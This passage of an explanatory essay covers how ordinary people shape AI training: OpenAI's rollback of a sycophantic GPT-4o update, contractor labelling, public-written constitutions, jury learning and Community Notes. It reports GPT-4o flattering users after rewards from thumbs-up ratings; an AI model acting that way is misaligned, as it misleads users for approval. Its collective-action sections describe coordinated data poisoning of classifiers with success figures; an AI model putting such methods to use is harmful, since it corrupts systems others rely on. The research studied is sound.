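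By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery before future releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behaviour problems block a release even when users' reactions look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

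OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The size of the thumbs signal's effect is unknown because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data, and OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

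Even so, the case is good evidence that users can influence a model in a direction its makers did not want, since OpenAI's own published principles discouraged flattery. It is even better evidence of the company's control. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, partly because of users' reactions after the release, and did not need the consent of the people whose ratings had contributed to the change. Some of the people who objected to the flattery may earlier have given a flattering answer a thumbs up, and OpenAI decided which reaction to act on.

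### Whether ordinary people's share is shrinking

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced in January 2022 that models "trained with humans in the loop" were now the default in the company's service for software developers. Those humans included the roughly 40 contractors mentioned earlier. Since then, AI developers have relied more on specialists, labels written by models, tasks that a program can check, and written principles. Each could reduce the share of training that depends on ordinary people's judgments.

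Companies are turning to specialists to train AI models, but the work doesn't always require specialist knowledge. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, from June 2026, features reporters who have taken such work, including one who worked for Meta. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI's projects, calls them "experts" and says it hires them for their expertise and judgment. Reviewers on Project Lily reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, far more than the workers in the union's survey. But they don't check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and one described the job as "very rote". Deciding whether a reply is condescending takes social judgment that most adults have, even when a company pays specialist rates for it.

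Models now write some of the examples that other models learn from. OpenAI said in 2025 that it trains on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", without giving the proportions. Model-written answers may still reflect human norms, since the older models learned from people, but those people had no chance to judge the new answers.

For some tasks, a program can provide the reward by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. People may have written the problems and tests, but no labeller has to read each attempt. If a company trains mostly on such tasks, people will provide a smaller share of the training signal. They may still keep their share of influence over social norms, because no program can test whether a joke at a funeral is tactless.

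Written principles can limit ordinary people's influence over norms more directly. OpenAI sets out its principles in the Model Spec, and Anthropic sets out its own in what it calls a constitution. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model, instead of people, uses written principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still judged which answer was more helpful. The company decides the principles, though there have been some trials of public input.

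The GPT-4o case shows that users' reactions can override such principles. OpenAI says it starts with the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs up and down to teach its models how to apply it. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet the updated model became more sycophantic, partly because of what users had rewarded. In Project Lily, people enforce the principles by applying the company's rules against flattery and pretending to be human.

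Evidence from 2026 also suggests that companies still want a great deal of human data. According to one internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google still has thousands of people rating its search and AI results. As of August 2026, OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

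The claim is about labellers' share of the training signal, which these figures don't measure. That share could fall even as the number of labellers grew from 40 to 10,000, if companies increased other kinds of training faster. No public source gives the share for any leading model. The rules against using AI to rate answers do show that OpenAI considers human judgment worth paying for, at least for some purposes.

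The more important change may be in how companies state their rules. The clients that Miceli and colleagues described already controlled the categories in 2019, through emails and documents that the public never saw. The Model Spec is public, so anyone can compare it with ChatGPT's behaviour and object to either. The more detailed guides for contractors are known only because somebody leaked them.

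### What insiders and companies leave out

All of these accounts come from a few people or from people with a stake in the matter. Cox's first article relied on documents and one person who worked with the prompts, and the second added other documents and four contractors. People who risk their jobs to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues. The leaked guides are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how anyone felt about the job, but they show only what OpenAI told contractors to do, not how closely contractors followed the guides or how much weight the ratings had in training.

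Confidentiality limits academic research too. Miceli and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could observe the work. In one project, workers in Sofia outlined and graded damage in photographs of cars, and the client would not let the researchers publish the labels because it considered them a competitive advantage. Some workers there also spoke too little English to answer questions in depth. The researchers could watch workers follow a client's rules but learned less about what the workers thought of those rules.

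OpenAI knows far more about its own training than any outsider, and in its account of the GPT-4o update it admitted mistakes that a company might prefer to hide. But it published the account within a week of starting to withdraw the update, and it chose what to include. It did not say how many ratings it had used or how much weight it gave them. A company could measure the influence of users, contractors and written principles by training the same model several times, leaving out one of the three each time, and then publish the differences. This would be expensive for a large model, but a company could start with a small one.

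## Trials that give the public more influence over training

Users unintentionally helped make GPT-4o flattering through their ratings, and OpenAI alone decided what to do about it. Researchers and companies have tried four ways of giving people more deliberate influence. Users can coordinate the data they supply, developers can choose whose labels count, the public can help write a model's principles, and a ranking can reward agreement between people who usually disagree.

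### Users who coordinate their data

One person's data has almost no effect on a large system, but a small group acting together can change it substantially. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows how the group's effect depends on its share of the data.

Their main case is a group that wants a classifier to connect a signal with a label. Freelancers might put an unusual dash in their résumés, for example, so that a job platform's classifier tags them as software developers. Members add the dash to the résumés they supply for training and, if they can, change the label as well. If the classifier is as accurate as possible on the data it receives, the group's success rate is at least

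1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ.

The success rate is the share of people who would get the label the group wants if they added the signal. α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ, which is at most 1, is how much less likely the wanted label is than the most likely one when the signal appears in ordinary data.

Suppose that one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the dash and that Δ is 1, the worst case. A group with 0.1% of the data will then succeed at least 90% of the time. If the dash appears in one ordinary résumé in 1,000, the formula guarantees that group almost no success, and the group would need about 1% of the data to be sure of 90%. A small group can succeed because the classifier learns what the dash means only from résumés that contain it, so members have to outnumber just the ordinary résumés that do.

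Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 real résumés, using a small language model that predicted freelancers' skills. Simulated members who could change both text and label controlled the model's answer with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Members who could change only the text needed about 10% of the résumés in the wanted category, which was 1% to 5% of the total. Even then, the model listed the wanted skill but did not reliably put it first.

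This sort of success benefits only people who know about the dash, and the classifier treats everyone else much as before. Getting a system to drop a pattern it has learned from everyone is harder. Hardt and colleagues also considered video makers who want a classifier to ignore a video's length. If knowing the length shifts the probability of a label by 5 percentage points on average, their formula guarantees 90% success only to a group that contributes half of the data. A group that objects to a widespread norm faces the same problem, because the system keeps learning the norm from everyone else's data.

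Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied the approach to a ranking system in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. They simulated fans who each added a new song to one playlist to get a streaming service to recommend it. They took a model that the service Deezer had used for all its customers and trained it on playlists from a collection of a million by American Spotify users. The table divides the share of other playlists for which the model then recommended the song by the share of playlists to which fans had added it, so a figure of 1 means that the two shares were equal.

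| Where fans put the song | About 200 fans | About 1,000 fans | About 2,000 fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same position in every playlist (best result) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| A random position | 0.00 | 3.36 | 4.32 |
| Straight after the least popular song in the playlist | 22.82 | 16.38 | 10.73 |

The last strategy works because the data contain few examples of what follows an obscure song, so one fan can determine what the model learns to recommend after it. With 200 fans, the model recommended the new song for about one playlist in 220. At best, the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared in the same number of playlists.

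Fans would need to know which songs are obscure, but a group with 1% of the playlists achieved more than 85% of the possible effect using play counts copied from Spotify's website. Other listeners lost little. Even when the group was large, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that suited the playlist, and the losses did not fall on any particular artist.

These results assume that everyone follows the instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. When 0.5% of the population took part, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members used the wrong character and the wrong label. A group half that size with 10% of its members making mistakes did better than the larger group with 40%. Mistakes in the text alone reduced success much less.

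Groups can also weaken each other's influence. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that two groups lost influence if they used the same signal to get different labels. Two groups that used different rare characters as their signals also interfered with each other, because the model's software treated both characters as the same one, which neither group could easily have predicted.

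*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. Groups that want the same label for the same signal count as one big group, and groups whose signals don't overlap each count alone. If equally large groups want different labels for the same signal, none is guaranteed any success. In one set of calculations, four groups together held 40% of the data. Their average guaranteed success was 97% when they were similar in size and shared an aim, and close to zero when their aims differed.

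Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations on stored data, in which nobody had to recruit participants. Real organizers also have to deal with free riders. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists this problem and the choice of training algorithm among the difficulties of such campaigns. A freelancer who hears about the dash, for example, can use it without having helped to plant it. The company can also override a campaign by stripping unusual characters from the data, discarding suspicious playlists or changing how it trains.

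The method works equally well for any organized group. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), Battiloro and colleagues imagine a city that uses a classifier to choose climate measures for each neighbourhood, partly from residents' forum posts. Residents near the water document their floods and agree to ask for rain gardens. This is ordinary campaigning, and the classifier would learn something true from it. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that stars, or one person who controls many playlists, could use the playlist method to become even more dominant. Coordination gives influence to people who are good at organizing, and they may have no better claim to it than the heavy users who supply most of a site's labels.

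### Choosing whose labels count

A developer who already has labels from many people can choose whose judgments a classifier should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that predicts how each labeller in a dataset would rate a new comment, based on that person's past ratings and the groups they belong to. The developer describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The program randomly picks labellers who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many such juries and takes the median, so that a few bad predictions can't decide the result.

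Changing one juror can reverse the verdict. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, and a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is above 1. If the program predicts an average rating of 1.4 from women and 0.7 from men, a jury of six women and six men gives the comment 1.05, which makes it toxic. Replacing one of the women with a man lowers the average to 0.99, so the comment no longer counts as toxic. The program can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which helps the developer see how much the result depends on who is judging.

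Gordon and colleagues used ratings of 107,620 social-media comments by 17,280 people. Their program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that predicts the same rating for everybody. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used people's groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating labellers as individuals. This fits the earlier finding that group membership is a poor predictor of how one person will label.

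The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to assemble a jury for an imaginary platform. White people made up 74% of the dataset's implicit jury, the people whose labels an ordinary classifier would learn from. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, who were very rare in the dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

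Random panels often include nobody from the group a comment insults, a problem this method addresses. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site whose members agree to reserve four of the 12 seats for people like those an article is about. In the trial, though, moderators chose the juries, and the people whose ratings filled the seats had no say. These jurors heard no arguments, never learned that they had served, and could not object to a prediction of what they would say. A developer who wanted a lenient filter could also keep trying juries until one let more insults through. Publishing the jury's make-up would at least let outsiders see and dispute the choice, which a majority vote among unknown labellers doesn't allow.

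### Letting the public write the principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public wrote a constitution like the one Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic ran the experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

The 1,002 participants were American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race, and they left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

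The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were duplicated, hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. They had also written 21 statements themselves to start the voting.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose the larger group has 65% of the participants. A statement supported by 95% of that group and 30% of the other has 72% support overall but scores only 0.29, while a statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.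 This put the cut-off at 0.723, and more than half of the statements scored below it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the process as more democratic but objects that it still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this objection, since the larger group could not win alone, but it does not protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group oppose a principle, it scores 0.81 and goes in, even if the opponents are the people it affects most.

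About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the necessary facts, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model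 refused to answer political opinion questions more often, and so matched the views of every political group slightly less well.

These differences suggest that the public's principles had an effect, although one pair of training runs can't show how much the results would vary by chance. The researchers did not measure how closely the model followed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. Participants never said which principles mattered most to them, so the model had to choose when two conflicted. The researchers also trained both models on the same human ratings for helpfulness, so the public had no influence over that part.

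Anthropic was free to ignore the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to questions on contested subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with the principles in its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the document to address some of the disagreements and set others aside, including participants' support for letting ChatGPT write erotica for adults and political messages for particular audiences.

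Ranking answers is easier than drafting rules, and it shows what people want in a concrete case. But someone then has to work out which rule would produce the preferred answers. OpenAI's staff did this and also decided which rules to adopt. In the Anthropic experiment, a statement that scored above the cut-off went into the public's constitution whether or not the researchers liked it.

### Rewarding agreement across divides

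Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, gives the public a continuing role. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's program then looks for numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

μ is a constant for all ratings, and i(rater) is higher for people who rate generously. The two f numbers represent viewpoints. If a rater and a note have f numbers with the same sign, the formula predicts a higher rating, and if the signs differ it predicts a lower one. X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. The program infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. What remains is i(note), the part of a note's appeal that viewpoints can't explain, and in the basic version of the system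 X shows a note if this number reaches 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and they fall into two camps with f numbers of 1 and −1. The first camp supplies 80% of the ratings.

| Note | Average rating, first camp | Average rating, second camp | Average of all ratings | f(note) | i(note) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases one camp | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Hidden |
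| Pleases both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Shown |

The first note has the higher average, but the program attributes its popularity to the first camp's viewpoint. Recruiting more raters from that camp would raise the average further but leave i(note) at 0.20. The real program also penalizes large numbers, and penalizes i(note) more than f(note), so it credits a note with general appeal only when raters' viewpoints explain its ratings poorly.

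Requiring agreement between sides makes the system harder for one side to capture than a simple vote. But an accurate note stays hidden if one side dislikes it, because the formula measures agreement rather than accuracy. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes volunteers had written were never published. Some of those notes were surely bad or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't show how many useful corrections readers missed.

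In July 2025 X began a trial in which AI programs could also write notes, which needed the same agreement from human raters as notes written by people. Researchers working with X have proposed training such programs on the raters' judgments, which would then serve as a training signal much like the comparisons used to train a chatbot. AI could supply notes for many more posts, but raters would still have limited time and would increasingly be choosing among notes that no volunteer had written.

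### Approval without power

Critics argue that exercises like these can make a company's decisions look democratic without giving anyone else control over them. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* calls this "participation-washing". A company picks the question, the participants and the method of counting, keeps the results that suit it, and can then say it consulted the public.

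Huang and colleagues write that invoking the will of the public carries a heavy responsibility, and they decline to claim that their participants spoke for Americans as a whole. They also acknowledge that asking people how a chatbot should behave could distract from decisions about how a company is run, on which nobody consulted the public.

The usual reply is that some public input is better than none, and the trials give this some support. Anthropic's staff had written a constitution with no specific focus on accessibility, and a thousand members of the public noticed the omission. The model trained on the public's version was less biased than the one trained on the staff's. If no one had held such exercises until companies gave up real power, the omission would have remained.

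The reply defends the exercises as a way of getting better advice, but the criticism is about authority. A company can learn a great deal from a survey without owing its participants anything. Whether participants have any authority depends on what happens when they disagree with the company. OpenAI could set aside the requests it disliked, Anthropic did not have to deploy the public's model, and a developer who dislikes a jury's verdicts can choose another jury.

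Community Notes raters have somewhat more authority than the participants in the other trials. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. A note that meets the rule appears without an employee's approval, even on a post by X's owner. The raters have no vote on the rule, which X can change at any time.
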